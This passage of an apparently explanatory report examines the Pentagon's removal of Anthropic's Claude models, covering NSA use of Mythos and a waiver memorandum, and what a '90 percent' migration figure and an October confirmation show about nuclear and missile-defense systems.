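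A waiver also can't have originally authorized the NSA's use of Mythos, which reportedly began by April, before the memorandum existed, but one could have authorized it later. The NSA is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so either Hegseth or the director of national intelligence might have approved a waiver. Whoever approved it would have reported it to the White House, but not necessarily to the public.

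The memorandum could also matter if Anthropic wins in court. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, the program behind the Maven system, told Breaking Defense that the administration might use the memorandum as a new reason to cancel Anthropic's contracts. A federal procurement lawyer considered this a long shot. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University read the memorandum as preparation for future disputes with other suppliers, and pointed out that officials would still have to write its terms into each contract.

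Relations between Anthropic and the rest of the government had improved by September. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company was back on good terms after a "kerfuffle". Michael replied that he was glad, but that the Pentagon still needed software it could use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal. He had said in May that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were on hold because of the company's lawsuit.

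If the NSA was still using Mythos in October, the Pentagon's confirmation that it had stopped using Anthropic's products was not true of the whole department. The officials may have meant only the older Claude models that Davies had ordered removed, or the NSA may have stopped using Mythos by then.

### What the progress reports reveal about nuclear and missile-defense systems

Davies's instruction to start with nuclear weapons and missile defense is the only public statement by an official specifically about removing Claude from these systems. Stanley spoke about operations in Iran. Michael singled out Maven and Palantir in September but gave no figures for other missions. The trial took place in theater commands, which do not normally include Strategic Command, whose mission is worldwide.

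Michael's figure of 90 percent doesn't supply the missing information because he didn't explain what he was counting. A workload could mean users, requests, programs or computing time. If one large program handled 9,000 requests a day and 100 small ones handled ten each, moving the large program would complete 90 percent of the removal measured by requests but only about 1 percent measured by programs.

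Even with a clear definition, an overall figure says little about a small part of the total. Suppose nuclear and missile-defense staffs accounted for a share *s* of the classified workload. In the worst case, all of the unfinished 10 percent was theirs. The smallest proportion of their work that could have moved is then

(*s* − 0.10) ÷ *s*, or zero if *s* is 10 percent or less.

If Anthropic's models accounted for 20 percent of the workload, at least half of their work had moved, but if they accounted for only 5 percent, anywhere from none to all of it might have moved. The smaller share seems more likely, because Claude's best-documented classified work was in Maven, on intelligence and targeting for operations such as those in Iran.

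The progress on Maven makes the figure even less informative about other systems. Michael did not say how much of the classified workload Maven and Palantir's other software made up. If, hypothetically, they made up 80 percent and had moved completely, the Pentagon had moved only half of everything else. If they made up 90 percent and had moved completely, it had moved nothing else. His two statements are therefore compatible with very little progress outside Palantir's software.

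It is also hard to tell from the order of the work how far nuclear and missile-defense offices had got. Davies's priority list suggests that any of them using Claude should have been among the first to switch. But any of their tools that fed data into certified systems would have taken longer to replace, and could well have been part of the last 10 percent.

The October confirmation is more useful because it applied to the whole department. If it was accurate, any nuclear or missile-defense staffs that had used Claude had stopped by October 12, unless they had an exemption the officials didn't mention. The confirmation does not show whether these staffs had ever used Claude, when they stopped, or whether their new tools worked as well. An office could also have met the deadline by switching Claude off without replacing it.

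Neither Michael's figure nor the October confirmation covers contractors' use of Claude, including by the companies that build missile defenses and nuclear weapons. Contractors had to report separately, through an online form described by Breaking Defense. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many companies completed the form, how many found Claude in their work, or how many missed the deadline.
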